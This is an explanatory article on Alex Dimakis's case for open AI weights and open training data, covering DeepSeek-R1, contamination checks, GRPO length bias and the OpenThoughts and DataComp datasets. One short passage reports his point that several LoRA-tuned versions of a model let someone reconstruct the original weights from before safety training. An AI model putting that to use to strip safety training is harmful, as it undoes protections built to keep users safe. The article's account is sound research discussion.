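# Alex Dimakis's public case for open models and open training data

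## Who is Alex Dimakis, and what has he said about open AI?

Alex Dimakis is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Bespoke Labs, a company that prepares training data for AI models. Since early 2025 he has argued on X that AI research needs published training data as well as models that anyone can download. Many researchers call for "open" AI, but they disagree about how much a developer has to publish before the word applies. Most of what Dimakis has written on the subject involves that disagreement.

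Dimakis earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2008 and then taught for twelve years at the University of Texas at Austin. On 17 December 2024 he announced his return to Berkeley in an X post, which is copied on the analytics site SuperX. He wrote that he would continue his Austin collaborations and remain chief scientist of Bespoke Labs, a job that would be easier from the Bay Area.

Dimakis's most relevant tie to Austin is the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), which he has co-directed. UT Austin leads the institute, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. IFML was among the first national AI institutes, announced in 2020. Much of its work concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Dimakis says that work underlies image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.

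### What "open" can mean

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. A "7B" model has seven billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run it.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the model a broad body of text and adjust its weights until it predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training then shapes the model for a particular use, such as reasoning step by step before it answers, and takes far less data. Bespoke Labs wrote in *Launching the Open Thoughts Project* that a few hundred thousand worked examples of reasoning are enough to improve a model's reasoning substantially, and a group of university researchers can realistically assemble that many.

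Developers often get training examples from another model. In distillation, a team asks a strong model (the teacher) questions, collects its answers, and trains a second model (the student) on them. The team needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights. So a company that publishes a model's full reasoning gives other developers useful training data, even if it publishes nothing else.

Open data also makes it easier to check for contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data, which inflates a model's scores. Close variants are harder to judge. On 24 January 2025 Dimakis posed an open question to his followers about a case his team had in mind while checking mathematics datasets. If the training data includes a question about how many ways there are to put 5 balls in 3 boxes, and the test has the same question with 6 balls and 2 boxes, is that contamination?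 If the balls are identical and the boxes are not, the answers are 21 and 7, so a model that had memorised the first answer would get the second wrong, while one that had learned the method, as training is meant to achieve, would get it right. Whether or not this counts as contamination, people outside the developer can look for such pairs only if the training data is public.

With those terms in hand it is possible to separate three degrees of openness.

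An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its developer releases the training data. Dimakis's most frequent example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

Dimakis calls the middle case "open data". In June 2025, he introduced OpenThinker3 as "the strongest 7B reasoning model with open data". His team had published the post-training examples, so outsiders can study how the model was trained to reason. But the team had started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba has not published that model's pretraining data.

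A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and all its training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the usual example. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for such releases and treats openness as a spectrum. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

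Dimakis uses the term "open source" more loosely than Lambert does. He applies it to models, software tools and datasets, so the term alone doesn't show how much he thinks a developer should publish.

### His statements in order

The 2025 posts below come from copies on SuperX, which end in mid-November 2025, so the long gap before July 2026 doesn't mean he stopped posting. Dates are in California time.

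- January 2025: In a thread on X he argued for small specialised models over one giant model.
- 20 January 2025: He praised DeepSeek-R1 and remarked that DeepSeek did not seem to have released the datasets behind it.
- 22 January 2025: He announced Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a reasoning model that his team released along with its post-training data.
- 5 June 2025: He announced OpenThinker3, together with the results of more than 1,000 experiments on which post-training data works.
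- 29 July 2025: He announced that IFML's funding had been renewed. Open source AI was among the aims he gave for its next phase, beside protein engineering, clinical imaging, noisy data and more reliable AI agents.
- 15 August 2025: He warned against trusting safety training done with LoRA, a cheap method that adds a small correction to a model's weights. Given a few differently corrected versions of one model, he wrote, it is possible to reconstruct the original weights exactly.
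- 18 October 2025: He was pleased to see another researcher use DCLM, a pretraining dataset he had helped build, as an archive of what the internet knows. It gave him the idea of measuring the historical impact of people and ideas that way.
- 29 October 2025: He set out what universities can contribute to AI, and called an open ecosystem "key for not falling into an oligopoly".
- 6 November 2025: He announced Datacomp-agent, an open project to curate training data for agents that work through a computer's command line.
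- 10 November 2025: He welcomed UT Austin's plan to double its computing cluster to more than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Several open datasets, he wrote, "critically rely" on it.
- July 2026: He quoted a passage on concentrated power from an essay by Andy Konwinski (2026), *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The words are Konwinski's.

Most of these posts either announce his own projects or comment briefly on other people's news and research. The post of 29 October is the closest to an argument. Another researcher had asked which questions academics can study that also matter to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Dimakis began with datasets and benchmarks. He thought universities were well placed to test models because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest, and he said that frontier labs very rarely release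 datasets (he added "afaik"). His second topic was the open ecosystem, which he granted frontier labs don't use, though he believed it influences their closed research. His third was fundamental research, where he pointed out that a handful of academics had kept neural network research going during the years when industry had no use for it.

The line about oligopoly is the politically significant part, but he did not develop it. Presumably he means that a business or laboratory that can download a good model does not depend on the few companies that sell access to the best ones. That would be an argument for open weights, but not obviously for publishing the data as well, unless people also need the data to build the next model themselves. The post does not discuss whether they do.

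The August post on LoRA is the only one in the list about a safety problem with model weights. Its result means that a developer who releases several fine-tuned versions of a model may also be releasing the original, from before any safety training. Dimakis presented this as a nice problem in linear algebra and tagged some colleagues who might enjoy it. He did not conclude that developers should withhold weights.

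### Small models and the case for openness

The January 2025 thread is about how to build AI systems, and one could accept it without caring about openness, but the two positions support each other. If useful systems consist of many small models, each trained for a particular job, many people will need a base model they can modify and good data to modify it with. A published dataset of some hundred thousand examples would matter much less if one giant model did everything, because the few companies that could afford to train it would set the terms for everyone else. This link is an inference from his positions, but it would explain why someone who favours small models spends so much effort on post-training data in particular.

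He had some evidence for this. In August 2024 Bespoke Labs released its first model, Bespoke-Minicheck-7B, which only checks whether a given source text supports a statement. Dimakis reported that it beat much larger general models at this task, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He was also struck by a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion weights, which he said outperformed Claude and Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

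Both results are for narrow tasks with clear right answers, where specialised training should help most. They show that a small model can beat a larger one on the kind of task it was trained for. Neither result tests whether a company is better off maintaining a dozen such models than renting one large one, which depends on how varied the work is and how quickly the large models improve. The distilled model was also good because it was trained using a much larger model, so at least in that case, somebody had to build the larger one first.

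### Talks and interviews

Dimakis also discussed openness in several conversations recorded around the time of DeepSeek-R1 with Dheeraj Pandey and Amit Prakash, two technology executives who host The Effortless Podcast. The first, *Alex Dimakis on Post-Training AI*, covers much the same ground as the January thread. It compares large generalist models with smaller specialised agents and discusses the use of synthetic data (examples written by a model) in post-training.

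The second, The Effortless Podcast's *Dissecting DeepSeek*, is more relevant. Seven and a half minutes in, it has a two-and-a-half-minute chapter called "Open Weights vs. Open Data: What Really Matters?" A later chapter discusses why OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that comes before an answer. This also concerns open data, because a rival would want those traces for distillation. In a follow-up episode, *Teaching AI to Think*, the three discuss two papers on training models to reason, then return to open weights, open data and open-source AI.

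The chapter titles and summaries are the podcast's wording, not Dimakis's. They show that by early 2025 he was treating weights and data as separate issues in conversation as well as in posts, but his posts and papers are better evidence of what he concluded.

In the abstract for a talk listed among AI Council's *2026 Talks*, Dimakis discusses legal and privacy problems that his posts don't cover. These problems increasingly hinder data sharing within the industry and make it harder to fine-tune, specialise or distill models. (The listing still has him at UT Austin, so the abstract probably predates his move.) They also make it harder for developers to publish their training data. Developers make their own weights, but the data often includes other people's writing and sometimes their personal information, which a company may have no right to share. Dimakis's partial answer is synthetic data,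 along with real datasets that researchers have augmented with synthetic elements such as better image captions. He recommends this as a subject for academics. Synthetic data works better for reasoning problems, where a model can write out the worked solutions, than as a replacement for the huge amount of web text used in pretraining.

### Bespoke Labs and his commercial interest

Dimakis also has money at stake. His company, Bespoke Labs, sells data work and announced $40 million in funding in July 2026. He openly lists his role as founder next to his professorship on his X profile. He has said that universities are the right place for evaluation because they have no conflicts of interest, but a professor who runs a data company has at least a potential one.

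It is less clear which way this interest influences him. Publishing good datasets advertises a firm that wants to be paid to make more of them, and it also attracts collaborators. Bespoke Labs leads the Open Thoughts project jointly with an academic group called the DataComp community, and the project's members include Stanford, Berkeley, the University of Washington, the Jülich Supercomputing Center and the Toyota Research Institute. Few young companies could afford that much research on their own, and Dimakis says the project depends on UT Austin's cluster. Open weights help the firm more directly, because every business that downloads a free model and wants to adapt it to its own work is a possible customer for data.

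But the firm is giving away a version of what it sells. Competitors can train on the published examples, and so can customers who might otherwise have paid. Publishing the recipes could cost the firm more than publishing the datasets, because once a team has written up which sources and filters work, anyone can apply the same method to their own questions. Some buyers will also pay extra for data that nobody else has, and a firm known for publishing everything would have trouble promising that.

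A company in this position can manage both pressures by publishing general-purpose data, such as school mathematics or programming puzzles, and charging for data made for a particular customer. Dimakis doesn't describe Bespoke's business this way in the posts above. If it does work this way, his commercial interest matches his public case on general-purpose data but not on custom data, which his posts on openness don't discuss.

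## Why does he say that weights are not enough without the data?

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Dimakis posted that its training recipe was simple, that the small distilled models reasoned very well, and that DeepSeek had not released its datasets ("if I understand correctly", he wrote, with a wry-faced emoji). He also wrote that DeepSeek "seems to be the best at executing Open AI's original mission right now". This was praise for DeepSeek and implicit criticism of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its research.

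Two days later he wrote more bluntly that R1 was "amazing but they did not release their reasoning dataset". In the same post, copied on SuperX, he announced his own team's substitute, Bespoke-Stratos, and its data "for the community to experiment with".

Dimakis doesn't explain in either post why the missing data matters. He gives some of the reasons in other remarks, and other advocates of fully open models give the rest.

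### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's R1, of several smaller distilled models, and of R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason purely by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks which are right. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The paper also gives the prompt, the learning rate and the number of training steps (10,400 for R1-Zero, with 32 questions in each).

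DeepSeek withheld the data from every stage of R1's training. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which DeepSeek's paper describes as web pages and e-books, mostly Chinese and English, with plenty of mathematics and code. For post-training, DeepSeek used a few thousand starter examples, then questions with checkable answers, then about 800,000 further examples (a figure also given in the updated version of a 2024 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). It also had 66,000 pairs of answers for training a model to score helpfulness, and 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. The paper gives the sizes of these collections and some details of how DeepSeek made them, but readers can't inspect the data.

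In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thought the recipe was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples, but he couldn't be 100% sure. If DeepSeek had published its training data, outsiders could have searched it for OpenAI's outputs, though they would still have had to trust that the data was complete.

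### What published data makes possible

The most basic use of training data is to repeat a result. Ben Recht, who also teaches at Berkeley, emphasizes this use the most. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) compares open weights to an .exe file, which people can run but not read. He argues that machine learning advanced fastest when researchers shared their datasets, code and benchmarks, and he traces that practice from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to protein structure prediction. Dimakis does not make this argument in his posts on R1, although releasing Bespoke-Stratos with its data is consistent with it.

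Checking for contamination is the use of training data that Dimakis raised himself, in his question of 24 January about balls and boxes. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities studied Olmo 3's training data and snapshots of the model saved during training. They found that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make progress look greater than it is, according to *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In Dimakis's example only the numbers change, but finding such near-copies takes the same kind of search, and nobody outside DeepSeek can run one on R1's data. DeepSeek says that it dealt with contamination in pretraining, but outsiders cannot verify this.

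Published data also lets researchers trace a behaviour to its source. Ai2 describes a project at UT Austin, Northeastern University and MD Anderson Cancer Center that used Olmo 3 and a search engine for very large text collections to study how models reason about drug names. Another group used Olmo to study whether a model's supposed knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Ai2 also cites a study of demographic bias in clinical uses, part of which relied on the model's weights and internal representations. Ai2 says a fully open model was essential in all three cases. It has an interest in saying so, and the claim is easier to accept for a search of the training text than for the bias study.

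Finally, a researcher who has the data can change it and see how the model changes. Dimakis comes close to making this point when he invites people to "experiment" with his team's dataset, and the thousand or so experiments behind OpenThinker3 were of this kind. Others are more specific. A thread on Tim Kellogg's website, *Bluesky Thread* (2025), suggests rebuilding a fully open model and adding data from one's own field partway through training. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, wants to study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls open weights without the data "open distribution".

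### Why do R1's wrong answers run long?

On 31 January 2025 Dimakis reported that R1 and other reasoning models write much longer answers when they are wrong than when they are right. He saw the same pattern when he ran the model repeatedly on a single question, so it is not fully explained by models writing more and failing more often on hard questions. He proposed "Laconic decoding", which runs the model five times in parallel and keeps the answer with the fewest tokens. In preliminary tests this added 6 to 7 points on AIME 2024, or about two more of its thirty problems. He considered it better and faster than consensus decoding, which takes the most common of several answers. It is presumably faster because the user can stop the other runs once the shortest has finished.

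Later work supports him. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that choosing the shortest of several solutions works better than making a single attempt, and that choosing the longest works worse. In a ByteDance study that The Decoder describes in *study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, the longer answer was more often wrong in 72 percent of the cases where a model had produced both right and wrong answers.

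Dimakis offered the finding as a way to get better answers and drew no conclusion from it about open data. Using it to show the limits of weights is an inference. It is a convenient example because he could find the pattern without the training data or even the weights, using only the full text of the answers from many runs of the model. Those runs don't show why the pattern exists. The model may simply keep searching when it has gone wrong, it may have learned the pattern from its training examples, or the training method may encourage it.

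*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a case for the training method. GRPO scores each answer against the others to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The version of GRPO they analysed then divides an answer's effect by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with standard GRPO and again with a version that left out both divisions. The second version gave much shorter wrong answers and performed about as well on reasoning.

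*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports longer wrong answers from another small model trained with GRPO. But the cause is still disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance each other in GRPO, so the length bias has little effect. Measurements in *R²PO* (2026) suggest that most of the length gap was present early in training. After 100 training steps, wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and right ones 212, compared with 295 and 212 for the fully trained GRPO model. That test used only a hundred school-level problems, so the evidence is weak.

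None of these training experiments was run on R1 itself. The formula in DeepSeek's R1 paper applies to whole answers and doesn't show the division by length, which comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, so it is hard to tell whether R1's training included that division. To settle the matter, an outsider would want the training code, the questions and examples, and snapshots from each stage to see when the gap appeared. The example therefore supports publishing everything, not just the data.

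Another result from the same paper depends more directly on data. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its work. Because DeepSeek had also released the weights of the base model, Liu and colleagues could run that model on 500 mathematics questions, and they found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any of that training. The weights let them trace the habit back to pretraining, but they would have needed the pretraining data to find out which texts it came from.

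They also noticed that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, oddly, did best without a prompt template, the standard wording that developers put around a question. The 7B model averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 23.8 percent with the traditional approach of showing it four worked examples first. Liu and colleagues guessed that Alibaba had pretrained the models on text in which questions and answers ran together, but they could not check this without Alibaba's data. If the guess is right, they warned, the models have already had something like post-training, so researchers should be careful about using Qwen2.5 to reproduce R1-Zero.

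### Cost, exact copies and competition

One objection is that hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training. Scientific American reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. That was cheap by the industry's standards. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi points out that volunteers can give their labour to open-source software, but training a model also takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for.

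This is a good objection to repeating all of pretraining, but a much weaker one to the other uses. Searching a dataset for test questions doesn't require training anything, and post-training experiments can be small. The best recipe in Liu and colleagues' paper, for example, took 27 hours on eight GPUs. Dimakis similarly wrote on 29 October 2025 that new methods for data curation and other problems "can be developed without massive compute, especially for post-training". Recht, however, wants outsiders to build whole models, and he admits that compute is the hard part. He hopes people will pool idle machines but hasn't yet worked out how to organise it.

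A participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, says that even someone with the money to retrain a model would not get the same one, and that nobody is rebuilding Olmo from scratch just to replicate it. That is probably right, but most experiments don't need an identical copy. Researchers who want to know what a dataset contributes can train two models that differ only in that dataset and check whether their results differ by more than chance would produce. Approximate copies can be informative too. Tunstall leaned towards believing DeepSeek because other labs had got good results from its recipe, though none of them could have reproduced R1 exactly.

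An inexact copy is less useful for proving that a developer published the data it used. Snapshots help because a checker can compare the original and the copy at many points in training. Blankvoort (2026) says in *The benefits of open-source AI* that data and snapshots together make a model fully and verifiably reproducible, which seems too strong if he means an exact copy.

Competition is a harder problem, because a developer that publishes its data also helps its rivals. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that developers will keep releasing even open weights only if they benefit from doing so. They used to benefit when volunteers built software around their models, but most models now work with the same software, so developers gain less. The essay is about weights, but the concern applies at least as much to data, which competitors can use to train their own models.

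Recht calls such arguments "specious" and replies that sharing made the whole field faster. He may be right about the field, but a company can still lose by sharing when its rivals don't. DeepSeek's choices are consistent with a competitive motive. Blankvoort notes that other developers adopted GRPO very quickly once DeepSeek had described it, while the company's high-quality dataset stayed obscure. DeepSeek may have thought the data was more valuable, though it could also have had legal reasons for withholding it. If competition stops companies from releasing data, most open data will have to come from universities, non-profits and firms, such as Bespoke Labs, that have another reason to publish. Dimakis's remark that frontier labs very rarely release datasets is consistent with this.

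### Copyright, privacy and the meaning of "open source"

Some developers could not lawfully publish their data. DeepSeek pretrained its base model partly on e-books, and permission to read a book, or even to train on it, does not include permission to distribute copies. Privacy is another obstacle. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the prompts for the helpfulness scorer came from users who had agreed to share their data to improve the model. Those users had not necessarily agreed to have it published.

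Recht thinks companies hide their training data because they acquired it illegally, and that their secrecy shows they don't believe their own claims of fair use. He points to Ai2, a project called Marin and, to some extent, Nvidia as evidence that developers can assemble training data without infringing copyright, though he grants that there are still unknowns about post-training data. But these examples are little help to the developer of an existing model, who can't go back and train it on different text.

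A compromise is to publish a description of the data instead. Stanford HAI would accept either the training data or "a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it". An auditor could use the account to check where the text came from and whether the developer had permission to use it. But a researcher who wanted to search for near-copies of test questions, or retrain with some of the data removed, would still need the text itself.

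People who try to define "open source AI" also disagree about whether the weights are enough without the data. The Open Source Initiative's definition, adopted in October 2024, requires detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. Its defenders can argue that people mostly want to adapt models, which they can do with the weights. Another participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* argues that data and code matter more than the licence on the weights. The participant gives the French company Mistral as an example of "open-washing", because it releases weights under a permissive licence without the data or code.

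Dimakis hasn't taken a clear side in that dispute, but it was the missing dataset that he complained about in R1, not the licence.

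## What have the open datasets he helped build shown?

If weights are not enough, open data should let researchers learn things they could not learn from weights alone. Since 2024 Dimakis has helped build several datasets that can be used to test this. He is one of dozens of authors on each of the papers about them.

### DataComp-LM: changing only the data

One language model may beat another because it has better data, a better design or more computing power. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition that isolates the effect of data. Every team starts with the same 240 trillion tokens of web text from the public archive Common Crawl and decides which text to keep. Each team then trains a model with code and settings that the organisers have fixed for each model size, and runs it on the same 53 tests.

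Li and colleagues tested whether the best data for a small model is also good for a large one by trying ten methods of selecting data at several model sizes. Scores for the smallest models, which take about 26 GPU-hours to train, had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for models with 7 billion weights. The correlation was 0.98 for models with about 3 billion weights. A group with little money can therefore learn something about which data would suit models it can't afford to train.

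The organisers ran 416 experiments of their own. They got their best results by having a small model score each web page and keeping only the high-scoring pages. Changing only the details of that filter raised a 7B model's score from 35 to 44 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words beat more elaborate filters, and human judgements of quality did not help much.

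The team used the resulting dataset to train a 7B model that scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much computation to train. The team released the text, the code and the models, so this project was more open than the reasoning models Dimakis worked on next.

### Bespoke-Stratos and the 47-fold claim

The Bespoke-Stratos dataset has 17,000 questions with worked answers by R1. DeepSeek used about 47 times as many examples, 800,000, to train its own distilled models. Bespoke Labs says in its *Bespoke-Stratos* announcement that its 32B model "almost reaches the performance" of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

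The published scores mostly support this. On AIME 2024, which has thirty problems, the Bespoke model scored 63.3 percent. DeepSeek's model scored 66.7 percent when Bespoke Labs tested it, a lead of one problem, but DeepSeek reported 72.6 percent, a lead of about three. The two models were also close on a larger set of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the Bespoke model scored 71.1 overall to DeepSeek's 72.2, but it fell well behind on the hard problems, 26.2 to 38.2.

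The claim does not extend to the 7B version. That model scored 20.0 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's 7B model scored 43.3 in Bespoke Labs' test. On LiveCodeBench, it was only about four points better than the Qwen model it started from. Bespoke Labs acknowledged this and asked how many examples a student model of a given size needs.

The project's later datasets suggest that a small student model needs many training examples. As the datasets grew from 17,000 examples to 114,000, then 1 million, then 1.2 million, the 7B models trained on them scored 14.3, 29.3, 60.7 and 69.0 on AIME 2024. (The first model's score was initially given as 20.0, but a later test put it at 14.3.) The recipes also improved, so dataset size doesn't explain the whole gain. The team had advertised using 47 times fewer examples than DeepSeek, but its final dataset had one and a half times as many as DeepSeek's.

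### What 1,000 experiments found

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report the results of that effort in *OpenThoughts*. They applied the logic of DataComp-LM to post-training. For each way of making data, they generated 31,600 examples, trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best-scoring method and moved on to the next decision about how to make the data. Working one decision at a time can miss choices that only work well together, but testing every combination would have taken far too many training runs.

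The team tried 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, with R1 writing all the answers. Models trained on questions from the best programming source averaged 38.8, compared with 21.6 for the worst. It made no consistent difference whether people or models had written the questions.

Combining sources for variety, as many developers do, did not make up for weaker questions. A mixture of the two best programming sources averaged 41.3, while a mixture of sixteen averaged 36.4.

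The team got better results by keeping hard questions than by picking questions at random. For programming, GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty. For mathematics and science, the team kept the questions that another OpenAI model answered at greatest length. The gain over random selection was about 6 points for programming and 4 for mathematics.

**Sampling and checking answers.** Asking the teacher each question 16 times gave the team 16 times as much data without any new questions, and students did about as well as when every question was different. More surprisingly, throwing out wrong answers didn't help. Students trained on mathematics answers that had passed a check by GPT averaged 40.0, against 41.6 for those trained on a random selection of the same size. Bespoke Labs had worked on this step for Bespoke-Stratos, where a better checker raised the share of answers it kept from 25 to 73 percent.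 The finding may apply only to small students, however. When the team went back to its 114,000-example dataset, it found that checking had lowered the 7B model's average by 3 points but raised the 32B model's by more than 2.

Models trained on reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored higher than models trained on reasoning from R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, even though R1 itself outscores QwQ-32B on several of the tests. QwQ-32B is the smaller of the two, and its reasoning may be easier for a small model to imitate.

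Dimakis observed that R1's shorter answers are more often right, but in these experiments, training on the teacher's shortest answers was no better than training on random ones. When the team cut out the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, examples shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 300 and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. A short answer may be the best one to pick from several attempts, but the student apparently needs long ones to learn how to reason.

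These results support Dimakis's case better than his posts do. Nobody could have worked out from R1's weights that training data drawn from sixteen sources works worse than data drawn from two, or that another model's answers make better training data than R1's.

### How good was OpenThinker3?

The final dataset has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Guha and colleagues compared the resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, with DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B (the next-best model with open data) and the Qwen model they had started from.

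| Test (percent correct) | OpenThinker3-7B | R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 8.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 42.7 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 33.2 | 52.9 | 24.6 |
| Average of 12 tests | 55.3 | 42.9 | 53.2 | 24.0 |

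The team had not looked at AIME 2025, HMMT or this part of LiveCodeBench while designing the dataset, so the lead over DeepSeek's model did not come from tuning the recipe to those tests. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen, so this comparison, unlike the 1,000 experiments, doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The dataset also beat rival datasets when the team trained the same Qwen model on each, which is better evidence for it.

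The science result is doubtful. Guha and colleagues give DeepSeek's model 33.2 on GPQA Diamond, but Bespoke Labs had measured 44.9 in January and DeepSeek reported 49.1. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at Ai2 tested both models on GPQA and found DeepSeek's ahead, 54.4 to 47.6. Small changes in prompt wording can change these scores a lot. In the OpenThoughts team's own tests, Nemotron-Nano scored 55.9 on GPQA Diamond with its usual system prompt and 23.2 with none.

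Ai2's tests confirmed the gains in mathematics and programming, with OpenThinker3 ahead by 17 points on AIME 2025 and 9 on LiveCodeBench. They also showed that the dataset had left out safety, as OpenThinker3 scored 31.6 on a set of safety tests, against 54.0 for DeepSeek's model. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, whose training data is not public, beat OpenThinker3 on mathematics, programming and science, so it was the better choice for someone who only wanted a good small model and didn't care how it was made.

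The paper also gives a working answer to the question about balls and boxes that Dimakis had asked in January. The team removed any training question that was at least 75 percent similar to a test question. They measured similarity as the length of the longest series of characters that both questions contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer question. Dimakis's two questions would differ in two characters out of about fifty, which makes them 96 percent similar, so the team would have removed the training question. A second rule removed anything that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test. The team tried both rules on 3,092 contaminated questions it had prepared, and the rules missed only 12.

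### From reasoning to agents

In December 2025 the same community launched OpenThoughts-Agent, apparently the project that Dimakis had announced a month earlier as Datacomp-agent. Each training example for an agent is a full record of a teacher model reading a task, running commands, seeing the results and trying again.

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report more than 100 experiments with such data. They note that DeepSeek's paper on its V4 model has more than 50 pages but only two paragraphs about training data, so Dimakis's complaint about R1 still applies to V4.

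As in the earlier work, the choice of tasks mattered most. Among 95 sources, the best raised an 8B model to 10.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and the worst left it at 0.4. One of the most useful sources was a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, with only 997 questions. Stronger models again did not produce better training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the tests, but models trained on its output scored lowest, averaging 11.9 percent against 18.2 for those trained on output from the Chinese model GLM-4.7. Other findings changed. Mixing four sources now worked about as well as mixing two, and better than using one. Having a model rewrite the tasks made no difference with 10,000 examples but helped with 100,000.

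The final 32B model averaged 44.8 percent on seven agent tests. Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which started from the same Qwen3 model and was trained on more than twice as many examples, averaged 40.9 percent. Most of the lead came from tests of fixing software bugs and calling tools correctly. The two models scored about the same on Terminal-Bench, and Nvidia's scored nearly 15 points higher on a test of medical record-keeping.

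### What "open data" leaves closed

Dimakis's label "open data" doesn't cover the pretraining data of the Qwen models that the student models started from, or the training data of the teacher models that wrote the answers. The developers of the Qwen and teacher models haven't fully published that data.

The starting model makes a large difference. Guha and colleagues trained both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen on 100,000 of their examples. Both improved by more than 30 points on AIME 2024, so the dataset doesn't work only for Qwen. But Llama finished at 37.0 and Qwen at 54.3, and outsiders can't find out what in Alibaba's pretraining data produced that gap. Raoof and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of their agent's performance came from Qwen3.

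Outsiders also can't check whether Qwen was trained on the test questions. This is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for comparisons between datasets, since any advantage was the same for every student model in those experiments. The HMMT result is also reassuring. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so it can't have memorised a contest from February 2025, yet training on the open dataset raised its score from 2.0 to 42.7. However, QwQ-32B came out after the contest, and nobody outside Alibaba can say what it was trained on.

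Anyone with the hardware can repeat the final training run, with or without changes to the dataset. They can also generate new answers with the teacher model, QwQ, because Alibaba published its weights. Ai2 did this for its own models after finding that a length limit had cut off some of the OpenThoughts answers. The selection of questions is harder to repeat because, although the questions are public, the models used to choose them run only on OpenAI's servers and may not always be available. A researcher who finds an odd behavior in OpenThinker3 can trace it to QwQ's answers but no further.

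### Comparison with Olmo

Researchers can trace a fully open model further back, to its pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, published the nearly six trillion tokens of text on which they pretrained Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 is also the most important independent use of Dimakis's data. OpenThoughts3 supplied about 941,000 (41 percent) of the 2.27 million examples used to teach its 7B version to reason. After training on these examples, the model scored 57.6 on AIME 2025, against 57.2 for OpenThinker3, and the two were level on LiveCodeBench as well. This shows that a team can reach OpenThinker3's level in mathematics and programming from a base model whose data is public. It isn't a clean test of the two starting models, because Ai2 had added plenty of other data, including some reasoning examples before post-training began.

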